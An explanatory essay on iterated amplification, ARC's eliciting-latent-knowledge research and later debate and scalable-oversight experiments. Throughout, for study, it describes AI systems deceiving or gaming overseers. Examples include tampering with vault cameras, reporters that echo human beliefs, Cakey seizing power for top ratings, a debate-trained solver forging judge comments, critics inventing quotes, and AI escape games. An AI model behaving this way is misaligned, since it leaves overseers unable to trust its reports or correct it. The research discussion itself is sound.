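In November 2021, on the forum page *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?*, Christiano still called amplification "a plausible algorithm" for training superhuman systems. He added that it was not really fleshed out and that its various versions were all unsatisfactory in some way. He also discussed the idea that learning could take place inside the tree. He said he didn't think it was "super obvious that this approach can't work", and that even in 2021 nobody had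 written up very clean arguments against it. There may be shorter ways to justify what a model has learned than retracing its training. For example, physics compresses many observations into a few laws, which people can check against new cases. Christiano's argument is most convincing for knowledge like a native speaker's, for which no short summary seems to exist.

His standard was also unusually strict. He wanted a method that would work however the facts about neural networks turned out, and he rejected a method if he could tell any plausible story in which it led to disaster or could not compete. He treated a story as plausible until someone showed otherwise. One advantage of this approach is that thinking of a single failure is often quicker than predicting how a system will usually behave. He thought there was only a 25% to 50% chance of finding a method that would pass, so we can infer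 little from amplification's failure about how it compares with other methods.

From early 2018, Christiano discussed his worries with colleagues at OpenAI, mostly Irving, and found that Irving had never been as concerned. Christiano attributed this partly to a difference in method. Irving, like most researchers, wanted something good enough to work in practice. Whether amplification meets that standard depends on how much useful knowledge is really beyond the reach of people with AI assistants, and how often a system would exploit the gap. Neither can be determined from Christiano's stories, so someone with Irving's standard could accept all of them and still think amplification worth building.

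Shah liked the general approach but asked how Christiano decided that an objection was serious enough to look for a new algorithm. People had said early on that amplification would have trouble with translation by people who knew only one of the languages, or with flashes of insight. To Shah, *Inaccessible Information* mostly stated the same objection more clearly and generally, so he wanted to know what had changed.

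Christiano replied that he had probably always been able to tell some story about how amplification might fail. He was most optimistic partway through writing an early post on the idea, but had a failure story by the time he finished it. He saw no sharp line between changing an algorithm a lot and replacing it. From 2016 he had spent more of his time on applied work, so his views on the theory changed more slowly. He had been unsure what a safe system would need to know about the AI it was supervising, and the answer seemed obvious to him only after he had worked through many examples. He did not mention any experiment that had changed his mind, and he said his reason for returning to theory was not a new belief that the algorithms weren't ready.

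## Why did Christiano leave OpenAI, and why did his new center study latent knowledge?

Christiano left OpenAI in January 2021 mainly because he wanted to return to theory. Amplification's limits explain which problem he took up next, though not when he left. His new organization, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), began by looking for ways to get a model to report its latent knowledge. In its first report, ARC argued that this problem would remain even if amplification worked as well as anyone could hope.

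### What he said in 2021

In his 2021 AMA, Christiano said he had always expected to go back to theory and didn't think OpenAI was the best place for it. He had stayed so long largely because he wanted to help start a strong team that applied the best available alignment methods to the newest models. He thought alignment might fail simply because people did a poor job under time pressure, and that such a team would reduce that risk. If alignment turned out to need big new ideas, the team could test and adopt them. Irving's departure left Christiano in charge of the team, which kept him there longer, but it became easier to leave after other colleagues left.

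Two of Christiano's remarks from that year seem to conflict. He denied that he had returned to theory because he had come to believe the algorithms weren't ready. But in the AMA he traced his current project to "getting a clear picture of the limits of iterated amplification".

The remarks are compatible if one is about when Christiano left and the other is about what he worked on next. By his own account, he had doubts about amplification from early 2018, three years before he left, so something else must explain the timing. Once he was free to do theory, he chose what to work on based on the limits he had found in amplification. Those limits also gave him a reason to return to theory, since there would have been less of it left to do if amplification had been nearly finished.

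Wentworth recalled that Christiano planned to return to foundational research if Ought's experiments failed, which suggests otherwise, but this is one person's memory of a conversation three years earlier. The experiments ended inconclusively, and Christiano's own explanations don't mention them.

Christiano also still saw some value in amplification. When someone asked him which safety research had reduced the risk from AI, he imagined a sudden jump in AI capabilities. He thought laboratories would then use human feedback with the best evaluations they could find, and that the existing discussion of debate and amplification would moderately help them use AI in those evaluations.

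Christiano thought the odds were about even that there could be an algorithm for aligning powerful systems that "really looks on paper like it should just work", and said most people around him were more doubtful. He also named questions he thought nobody had written up well, including how much people can verify and how "alien" AI systems' knowledge will be. ARC's first problem came from these questions.

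### A game between a builder and a breaker

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes ARC's method as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train a model. The breaker describes a situation in which the training might fail, including how the model works inside and how people answer questions. The builder then says what the model should learn in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad model that the same training could produce instead. The builder can argue that the breaker's story is inconsistent or that training would avoid the bad model. If that argument fails, the builder has to propose something new.

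The game applies Christiano's strict standard, so the breaker's story only has to be plausible. ARC chose this standard because it feared that a method suited to human-level AI would stop working soon afterward, before anyone could replace it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges on its website that this approach "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models". A method that fails in the game might still work on every model anyone builds. But researchers can rule out many ideas on paper in the time it would take to test one. The approach gave ARC a reputation for being unusually theoretical, according to a visitor's account, *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025).

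### The guarded diamond

The report's main example is an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI's core is a predictor, which uses a camera's view and a planned series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. The AI then searches for the actions whose predicted video would get the best rating.

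A powerful enough search may find a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera. People would see a diamond in the video and approve the plan. But the predictor could not have predicted that video correctly unless its calculations somehow reflected the tampering. This information about the tampering is latent knowledge, and getting the predictor to report it is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

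Christiano and colleagues wanted to add a reporter, a part that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. A "no" would be enough to reject the plan, so people wouldn't need to understand how a theft worked. More cameras would help, but ARC didn't want to depend on adding sensors faster than the AI could find ways to fool them.

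The obvious way to train the reporter is to use simple situations in which people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers harder questions honestly. The trouble is that two very different reporters would do equally well in training:

- The direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and puts that into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as the answer.

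Write z for the predictor's internal state, v for the predicted video and a for the actions. The direct translator computes some function T(z), and the human simulator computes H(v, a). In every training example,

T(z) = H(v, a),

so nothing in the data favors one over the other. They give different answers only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, and those are the cases that matter.

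Human mistakes make this worse. Suppose people label 10,000 examples and get 50 wrong. The direct translator matches 99.5% of the labels and the human simulator matches all of them, so training favors the simulator. The same incentive later appeared in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, where strong models learned to copy their supervisors' errors.

ARC had no formal definition of what it means for a model to know something. It counted only clear failures, in which the question is straightforward, the answer is plainly wrong and the model has the relevant information. For example, a model might correctly predict the effects of a theft but report that no theft took place.

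### Where amplification comes in

One possible remedy is to train the reporter on cases that would fool most people but where somebody knows the truth. A person could operate the vault, try to trick other people, and label the results. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong in training. One that simulates a more careful person, who checks all 100 flaws, gets it right but would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

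The next idea is to improve what people understand. Christiano and colleagues considered using amplification, debate or recursive reward modeling to train AI assistants that could do science and explain the results to people. They said these methods had many potential problems, but assumed for the sake of argument that they would work. They explained that Christiano had explored the obstacles to debate and amplification, and thought the most severe ones would come up even under this assumption.

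Their counterexample is that "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, keeps whatever improves predictions, whereas assistants can teach people only what people can follow. The two processes may not acquire the same knowledge from the same amount of computation. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, might take much less computation to train than a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does.

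The amount of computation matters because ARC wanted a solution that needed only slightly more than the unsafe system, so that it would be practical for developers to use. Suppose training the vault's AI takes 100 units of computation, and assistants would need 10,000 units to teach people everything it knows. If developers can use only 110 units, people learn only part of it. A reporter that simulates these better-informed people passes every test they can devise, but misses any tampering that depends on what they haven't learned.

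This is Christiano's earlier doubt about learning from data, applied to a case where amplification otherwise works perfectly. ARC claimed only that such a gap was plausible and did not measure how large it would be. If assistants could explain most of what matters with reasonable resources, amplification might be good enough in practice. Imitative generalization was supposed to close the gap, but it could give people an accurate description of the world in which they couldn't recognize anything as a diamond.

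Amplification also appears in ARC's larger plan, which the report illustrates with an AI called Cakey. Its developers train it to bake delicious cakes, and it eventually seizes power so that it can force everyone to give its cakes top ratings. To build a safe replacement, developers would:

1. Use imitative generalization and amplification to find instructions that let assisted people make equally good cakes.
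2. Solve ELK, so that people can tell what the model of the world in those instructions implies for things they care about.
3. Work out how a person with amplified abilities should score possible futures, mainly by whether people stay safe and keep their options open.
4. Distill those scores into a reward model and use it to train the new AI.

ARC thought step 2 contained much of the plan's difficulty. The plan still needed amplification to work, but it also needed a solution to ELK, a problem that amplification had left open. ARC put its own effort into ELK and mostly assumed that amplification could do what the plan required.

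### Penalizing the wrong reporter

Since better data didn't seem to be enough, Christiano and colleagues looked for differences in how the two reporters compute their answers. Training would then minimize

errors on the questions + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. If both reporters make no errors, the one with the lower penalty wins. The report found a counterexample to each penalty:

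| What the penalty discourages | Why it might work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor is large enough, translating it is even more complex |
| Long computation | The translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out | If the predictor is very large, looking up an answer may take longer than simulating a person |
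| Reliance on the predictor's last steps | The simulator needs the finished video | It may be clear early on that people will believe the diamond is safe, before it is clear whether it is |
| Working with many different predictors | The simulator needs only the video, so it works with almost any predictor | A simulator could include a check that makes it give nonsense with any other predictor |
| Inconsistent answers | The simulator reports tampering only where people could notice it | A reporter could learn to give false answers that are consistent |

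These failures didn't discourage ARC, because several penalties seemed to handle the simplest version of the problem. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution existed and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### Objections to ELK

The examples in the report assume that both people and the predictor reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. Real neural networks are much messier. ARC argued that a good method should still work if a model happens to reason in this simple way, and that messier models would probably make honest reporting harder. This justifies using the examples to reject methods, but passing them wouldn't be enough reason to trust a method, and ARC expected to need experiments at that stage.

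Some readers asked whether the questions were as clear as the Alignment Research Center (ARC) assumed. In a comment on *ARC's first technical report*, the forum post announcing the work, one reader distinguished cases where the camera hides a clear answer from cases where the world has become so strange that people would have to think further about what the answer should be. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report, replied that ARC was leaving the strange cases aside but still wanted to handle thefts that nobody could understand, as long as the outcome was simple, such as a missing diamond.

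Charlie Steiner, another commenter, doubted that this distinction would hold, because what counts as "the same diamond" depends on how people think about objects, and a system that searches hard enough will find cases where the details matter. Someone on ARC's side conceded in reply that they had no precise definition of an unambiguous question, but pointed out that the known methods already failed on perfectly clear questions. That justifies postponing the objection but doesn't answer it, because a method that handled all the clear cases would still have to deal with the unclear ones.

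In another round of the game, a commenter proposed measuring the distance between states in the machine's model and a person's model by comparing what each predicts will happen after various actions. People would then distrust reports about machine states that were far from any human one. The counterexample was an AI that connects the camera to a box simulating what a person expects to see. The tampered state then leads to the same observations as the good one, so the distance between them is zero. The commenter accepted this but thought the AI would have little reason to find such a narrow strategy. The reply was that real goals get harder to achieve as tasks become more ambitious, while faking the camera's view stays about as hard.

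The most practical objection is that ELK may never need a worst-case solution. According to Christiano and colleagues, people who expect alignment to work out usually hope either that models trained on easy questions will answer hard ones honestly, or that people can use weaker AIs, supervised with methods such as debate, to solve the problem before it becomes serious. OpenAI later pursued the first hope in its weak-to-strong experiments and the second in its August 2022 plan. ARC thought its work would be useful in either case, because developers would learn from it which failures to watch for and how far to trust debate.

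### From ELK to heuristic arguments

ARC hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 toward either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem was hard. It ran a contest that year with prizes for new proposals. One participant later wrote on LessWrong that the report's main value was in showing the builder and breaker at work. Another reviewer praised the report for drawing so much attention to an old problem, but added that ELK was still unsolved as far as they knew.

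ARC then turned to heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity from the structure of a system by assuming that its parts are independent unless there is a known reason not to. ARC hoped to use such arguments to explain a network's behavior and then detect when the network produced a good result for an unusual reason. It called this mechanistic anomaly detection. In the vault, the camera normally shows a diamond because a diamond is there. If the camera shows one because someone has tampered with it, a method that tracks the reasons for a result could flag it without having to translate the predictor's internal representations into human terms.

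ARC's group for evaluating AI models is now a separate organization called METR. Christiano joined the US government in 2024 as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. NIST, the agency that housed the institute, describes his job in its profile *Paul Christiano (Fed)* as designing and running tests of advanced models, especially for abilities that affect national security.

In September 2026, Christiano joined the board and safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He kept a government advisory post but agreed to stay out of matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI within a year and 15% within three years. By mid-November, his estimate for the next year had risen to about 10%, Constantin (2026) reported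 in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

The statement describes much the same danger, though it doesn't discuss amplification or ELK. Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to undermine human control and hide the evidence.

### Beating random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is currently researching how to estimate how often a model will do something terrible. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) begins with a simple plan for making a model safe. Developers build a detector for catastrophic outputs, perhaps a group of language models that investigate together. They then search for inputs that lead the model to produce such outputs and train it to stop.

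The plan has two weaknesses. A model smarter than the detector might fool it, which is close to the problem in the vault. And if catastrophes are very rare, testing the model on random inputs may never find one. ARC has concentrated on this second weakness.

Suppose the detector raises an alarm only when an output meets three conditions, each of which has a one-in-a-million chance. If developers can see from the model's structure that the conditions are independent, they can multiply:

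10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ samples to find this out. Estimating each condition separately takes about three million.

ARC's Matching Sampling Principle generalizes this idea. It says that if you can estimate something about a network by random sampling, some method that works from the network's structure can do at least as well with the same amount of computation. Such a method has to satisfy

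(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance

in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. For ε = 0.1, this means matching the accuracy of 100 random samples in the time needed for 100 runs. The method also gets an explanation of the network's structure, which may be about as long as the network's own list of weights. To prevent the explanation from simply stating the answer, the full version of the principle requires the method to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions.

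ARC calls such methods "mechanistic", though it has no formal definition of the word. The basic rule is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. For example, suppose a network has 2²⁰ possible inputs, about a million, and a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for its average output. If someone tests 100 inputs and gets 1 every time, the estimate from sampling is 1. A mechanistic method's estimate is 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, until it is given an explanation of why the output is always 1.

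In ordinary situations, sampling would probably give a better answer. But a deceptive model could behave well on every input anyone tests, and ARC wants a method that such a model couldn't fool. ARC believes that an explanation always exists when a network behaves in a way that would be very unlikely by chance.

The results so far are for much simpler systems than a modern language model. According to a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's team moved from estimating the probability of rare outputs to theoretical work on small networks with random weights. By 2026, ARC had an algorithm for such networks that was more efficient than sampling, and it had started a public contest to improve its methods. Its 2025 post reported only partial progress on trained networks, for a two-layer network in which training had changed just one layer. ARC credits Christiano as a collaborator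 on a recent post, so he still takes part in some of this work.

This departs further from amplification than ELK did. In amplification, every step has to make sense to a person. ARC now expects that its explanations may be as large as the networks and just as incomprehensible, so an algorithm will have to read them. This approach follows naturally from Christiano's doubt that people could retrace everything a model learns.

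ARC's website still refers readers to the ELK report for its broader agenda, but large parts of that agenda are unfinished. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher, speaking only for himself, wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single nontrivial example of how to find structure in a network and use it to improve an estimate. He wrote that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". He also reported that mechanistic anomaly detection was mostly on hold because nobody had stated it as a precise mathematical conjecture.

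He thought the most neglected part of the agenda was the question of what AI should be aligned to. In the 2021 plan, a person with amplified abilities would have scored possible futures. He wrote that the best current plans rely on the user's future self, or on the model's guess about what an idealized future self would want. ARC had spent very little time on this question recently, and he didn't expect to be able to test any method for answering it for years. The staff is also small. Christiano said in 2021 that he expected to want ARC to grow to at least ten people, but *Heuristic explanations*, an outside review, puts the number working full-time on this research between one and ten.

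## What have later experiments shown about amplification?

Since 2022, researchers have tested parts of amplification, mostly through debate, a closely related method. Debate usually helps a judge who lacks information the debaters have, but helps less reliably when everyone sees the same material. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind found that training a model with debate made it less likely to fool a weaker judge, at least in mathematics. Teams of AI agents have also split a very large task into pieces that a computer could check. These results partly support OpenAI's choice of simple critiques, but they are weak evidence about questions whose answers nobody can check.

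### Debates about hidden texts

OpenAI's 2019 debates were about physics, where even an honest expert could struggle to explain the right answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used easier questions, closer to Ought's album reviews. A judge had to answer a hard question about a science fiction story without reading the story. Two debaters had read it, and one defended the right answer while the other defended a wrong one. Both could show the judge short quotes that the software had verified. Most of the participants were on New York University's debate team.

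After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's final score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability given to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who gives the right answer 90% after continuing twice scores about −0.25. One who gives each answer 50% at the start and stops scores −1.

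For comparison, other judges questioned a single expert, who had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer to defend. Michael and colleagues called this setup consultancy, and it imitates the worst case of RLHF, in which people can't tell true answers from false ones that sound good.

Judges were right in 84% of the human debates and 74% of the human consultancies. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the researchers had added consultancy partway through the experiment. But human debate was the only condition in which judges scored better on average (−0.89) than they would have by stopping immediately with 50% on each answer.

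With GPT-4 as the expert, debate made no detectable difference (78%, compared with 80% for consultancy). GPT-4 often repeated quotes and was bad at defending wrong answers. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time.

Only a few months later, language models were doing much better as debaters. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions from the same collection. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive one. Judges then got this share of the questions right:

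| Help for the judge | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. The debate result is encouraging because training with debate would reward persuasiveness. It also supports the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when a quote can settle the matter.

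Ought had not made its similar game work reliably, but its judges passed subquestions down a tree and saw very little text. In the later experiments, a single judge followed the whole exchange. Much of Ought's difficulty may therefore have come from this recursion, which the later experiments left out.

### When the judge sees the same material

A debater who quotes from a hidden text gives the judge new facts, and this could explain most of the benefit. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore also tested questions in mathematics, science and logic where the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable.

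Debate beat consultancy on all types of task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant is wrong half the time. Comparing debate with a judge who answers alone is a harder test. When a text was hidden from the judges, most did better with debate than alone, though they did better still when they could read the text themselves. Without a hidden text, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little, but it made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, a judge of about the same ability, and the weakest judge did better alone. Cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect.

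Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for what determines whether debate helps. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. With three of the five pairs of models they tried, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. Debate had no effect with the other two pairs.

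In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism instead of checking it. These differences plausibly explain the results, but five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

Elasky and colleagues also found that letting the two sides reply to each other added nothing, so a single critique provided nearly all the benefit. This supports OpenAI's decision to start with critique models rather than full debates. But replies may matter more once critics have learned through training to win by any means.

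In these experiments without hidden information, the judges were AI models. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about technologies that few of them would know well. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s had limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

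People's accuracy rose from 41% before a debate to 58% after it, while consultancy brought no improvement. Debate can therefore correct mistaken beliefs, but 58% is far too low for reliable supervision, since guessing between two answers would be right half the time. Weighted voting among several judges raised accuracy from 46% to 65%.

AI judges benefited less consistently than people. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. A method that helps people may therefore not help the AI judges that would replace them in large-scale training.

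### Rules that deal with obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano found no way to stop a debater from using a long argument whose faulty step neither side could find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed rules under which an honest debater doesn't have to find the faulty step.

They illustrate the problem with prime numbers. A dishonest debater multiplies two huge primes and claims that the result is prime. A quick test shows this is false, but finding the factors could take longer than anyone can wait. The debater splits all possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. At least one of these claims is false, and neither side knows which. Under the old rules, the honest debater had to pick one to attack and would almost certainly pick a true one.

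Under the new rules, one debater, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover then must choose a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim and ends at a small claim that a person judges. The prover gets a larger reward for finding larger errors.

Suppose there are ten ranges, and exactly one contains a factor. The estimator gives each range a 10% chance of containing it. Whichever range the prover chooses probably contains no factor, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover splits that range into ten, the estimator can give each part a 1% chance, and the error shrinks to 0.01. The prover gains almost nothing by hiding the mistake, because it can't find the mistake either.

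But the estimator could also give low probabilities to the steps of a correct argument. To let an honest prover win, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that it can find a *stable* argument, one that doesn't depend too much on a few steps. Let z be the right answers to the subclaims, and let z′ be a version with errors in which each answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if, for any pattern of such errors,

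P(z′ leads to a different conclusion from z) ≤ ρ × ε.

Suppose you want to know whether most studies of a drug show that it works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to change the majority. If you choose that quarter at random, each favorable study has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. The same reasoning gives very different values for other arguments:

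| Argument | ρ |
|---|---|
| Two thirds of the studies are favorable | 4 |
| 50 of 99 studies are favorable | 50 |
| A chain of 1,000 steps, all of them necessary | 1,000 |

If an argument is unstable, the estimator can still defeat a false conclusion, but an honest prover may lose when defending a true one, so the method is safe but not useful for such arguments.

The result also requires an honest prover that can answer every subclaim, so it doesn't solve Christiano's Klingon problem, in which a model may be unable to recall the sentences from which it learned a word. The estimator's work includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also had to correct an error in their main theorem that came from how an earlier version defined stability.

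*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents simpler rules that work for the same class of problems. The second debater either shows that the first debater's argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. Suppose the first debater says that two thirds of studies support a drug, when no more than half do. At least a quarter of the studies claimed as favorable are then not favorable, so picking one of them at random finds a false claim at least 25% of the time.

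If the debate has five levels like this, the chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. The judge has to repeat the debate several thousand times to be confident of catching the lie, whereas to check every branch, with 99 studies at each level, the judge would have to check about 9.5 billion claims. Under these rules, each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does. The older rules guaranteed good results only on average over many questions.

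Barnes and Christiano had already made an exception for arguments that can survive several mistakes, but doubted that it covered many important decisions. The new work makes this exception precise but does not show that it applies more often than they thought. Li and colleagues proved that no rules can do substantially better if they use people's judgments only as answers to separate questions, without assuming anything about how the answers are related.

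Both groups think people should distrust fragile arguments anyway when each step depends on a vague human judgment. That is sensible advice for deciding whom to believe, but it doesn't help when a question has only fragile arguments on both sides. How useful debate and amplification could be depends largely on how many important questions are like this, which is still unknown.

A more practical worry is that the judge may have to read too much of a long debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) argues, again from theory, that the judge may need to read only a very small part of the transcript, even for complex problems.

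### Using each model to supervise the next

Iterated amplification relies on each model to help supervise a slightly stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a chain of this kind would succeed. They had language models play four games in which a "guard" tries to stop an opponent. They rated the models with Elo scores, as in chess. If the guard's rating in a game is G and the opponent's is H, the guard's chance of winning is

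1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A guard rated 400 points lower wins 1 game in 11. Engels and colleagues measured how skill in each game rose with a model's general ability, then calculated the chance that every guard in a chain would win. For a final opponent 400 points above the first guard in general ability, the best chains had these chances of success:

| Game | What the guard has to do | Chance of success |
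|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden harmful behavior in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The 51.7% win rate in Debate is hardly better than chance, because a judge who chooses at random wins half the time. Random players almost never win the other games, so Debate's higher win rate doesn't show that it is much safer.

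The calculation showed that adding steps helps if the guard's skill rises faster with general ability than the opponent's does. If the opponent has a large advantage, a single step is better because every extra step is another chance to fail. Engels and colleagues did not run a chain in which each model helps train the next, so these rates are extrapolations from simple games. They are not a reliable estimate of how amplification would perform, but they are a reason to measure how often each round succeeds before depending on many rounds.

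### Training a model with debate

Debate was originally meant for training models, but the experiments so far have used it to judge the work of finished ones. OpenAI also stopped before the training step in its earlier critique papers.

Google DeepMind took that step, using an AI judge instead of a person. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model both to solve competition-style math problems and to criticize solutions. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions and did not change during training. It voted eight times on each solution, so if six votes favored the solution, the solver got a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

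When the solver trained without a critic, the judge gave it higher and higher rewards while its answers got worse. The solver learned to write comments that appeared to come from the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training, nearly all of its solutions included them. With a critic, the judge continued to recognize correct answers about as well for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

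The model's best accuracy was 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. A model that trained directly on the right answers reached 77.3%. By the measure Burns and colleagues used for weak-to-strong generalization, debate recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

of the possible improvement. Two percentage points is a small gain, but the steady accuracy is more important. Developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when a model starts fooling the judge, so they can't stop training at the best moment.

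Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it decided. Letting the solver reply to the critic now helped, though Elasky and colleagues had found this useless without training. This is some evidence for the old idea that longer debates can make up for a weaker judge. But the solver also learned to answer in capital letters, and the critic learned to invent quotes and accuse the solver of mistakes it hadn't made.

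The method also needed a limit on the length of criticisms, which debate theory doesn't include. Without a limit, critics soon won nearly every debate because the judge favored long criticisms. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think that without some restrictions, training with debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and others, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly misled the judge.

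This is the strongest experimental support so far for using debate in training, but it does not show that OpenAI should have tried it in 2022. GPT-4 was still a poor debater in 2023, and nobody has shown that the method works on tasks without definite right answers, where persuasive but wrong arguments may be harder to recognize.

### Training on a model's own reasoning

Developers now often train models to write out long reasoning before they answer. The model tries a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful reasoning more likely. This looks rather like amplification and distillation, because a slow process produces better answers than the model could give at once, and the model then learns from them. If A(n) is the model after n rounds, the next model is, in simplified form,

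A(n+1) = Reinforce(Reason(A(n)), checker).

The main difference from amplification is that the method uses the checker instead of a person to judge answers, and nobody has to approve the steps. Errors are less likely to accumulate from one round to the next because the model is tested against the same outside standard each time. AlphaGo Zero had this advantage too. But a model can reach a right answer through reasoning that no person would accept, and the method cannot be used on questions without a checker.

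The model usually still writes out its reasoning after training, so developers have only partly distilled the slow process into a fast one. The model also doesn't have to split a problem into pieces that separate copies could handle.

The system described in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), which writes mathematical proofs, is closer to amplification. A correct final number isn't enough in a proof, so the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model, the verifier, to find problems in proofs and another to write proofs that would pass. It also had a model check whether the reported problems were real. As the proofs got harder, DeepSeek used more computation to check each one and trained the verifier on the results, without having people label those proofs.

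That last step resembles one round of amplification followed by distillation, because many slow checks produce a judgment and the verifier learns to reproduce it. Li and colleagues call the whole procedure debate-like because one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI had proposed this second level of criticism but left it for future work.

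Still, no person takes part in every round, and mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof valid. On a question without such a standard, a system that trains mainly on its own judgments might become more consistent without becoming more accurate. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes debate between copies of a model and training on a model's own output as ways of making its answers more coherent. ARC had warned that a model can learn to give false answers that are consistent with one another, so coherence alone would not solve the problem of latent knowledge.

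### Fermat's Last Theorem and teams of agents

The largest demonstration of dividing up work also comes from mathematics. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, as Anthropic described in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, but not in a form that a computer could check.

The agents used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps mathematical statements in a tree and links them with proofs in the programming language Lean. According to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University research group whose members helped build the platform, the agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of code. Anthropic says they produced about six billion tokens. Prove2Me stored each statement separately from its proof, along with a description in ordinary language, so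 agents could find and reuse each other's results.

This was much more successful than Ought's relay, in which players had ten minutes to understand a stranger's notes. In Lean, an agent that needs a theorem only has to know what it states, not how another agent proved it. Every theorem therefore provides a clean way of passing on work, which Wentworth had argued is scarce between people.

Lean also prevents errors from building up. If each of 29,500 necessary steps had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of all of them being right would be less than one in a trillion. Lean rejects any proof that doesn't follow from its assumptions, so the agents could find and fix mistakes as they worked. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the finished proof has no gaps and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. A dishonest agent could not have hidden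 a faulty step in a long argument, because Lean checks every step.

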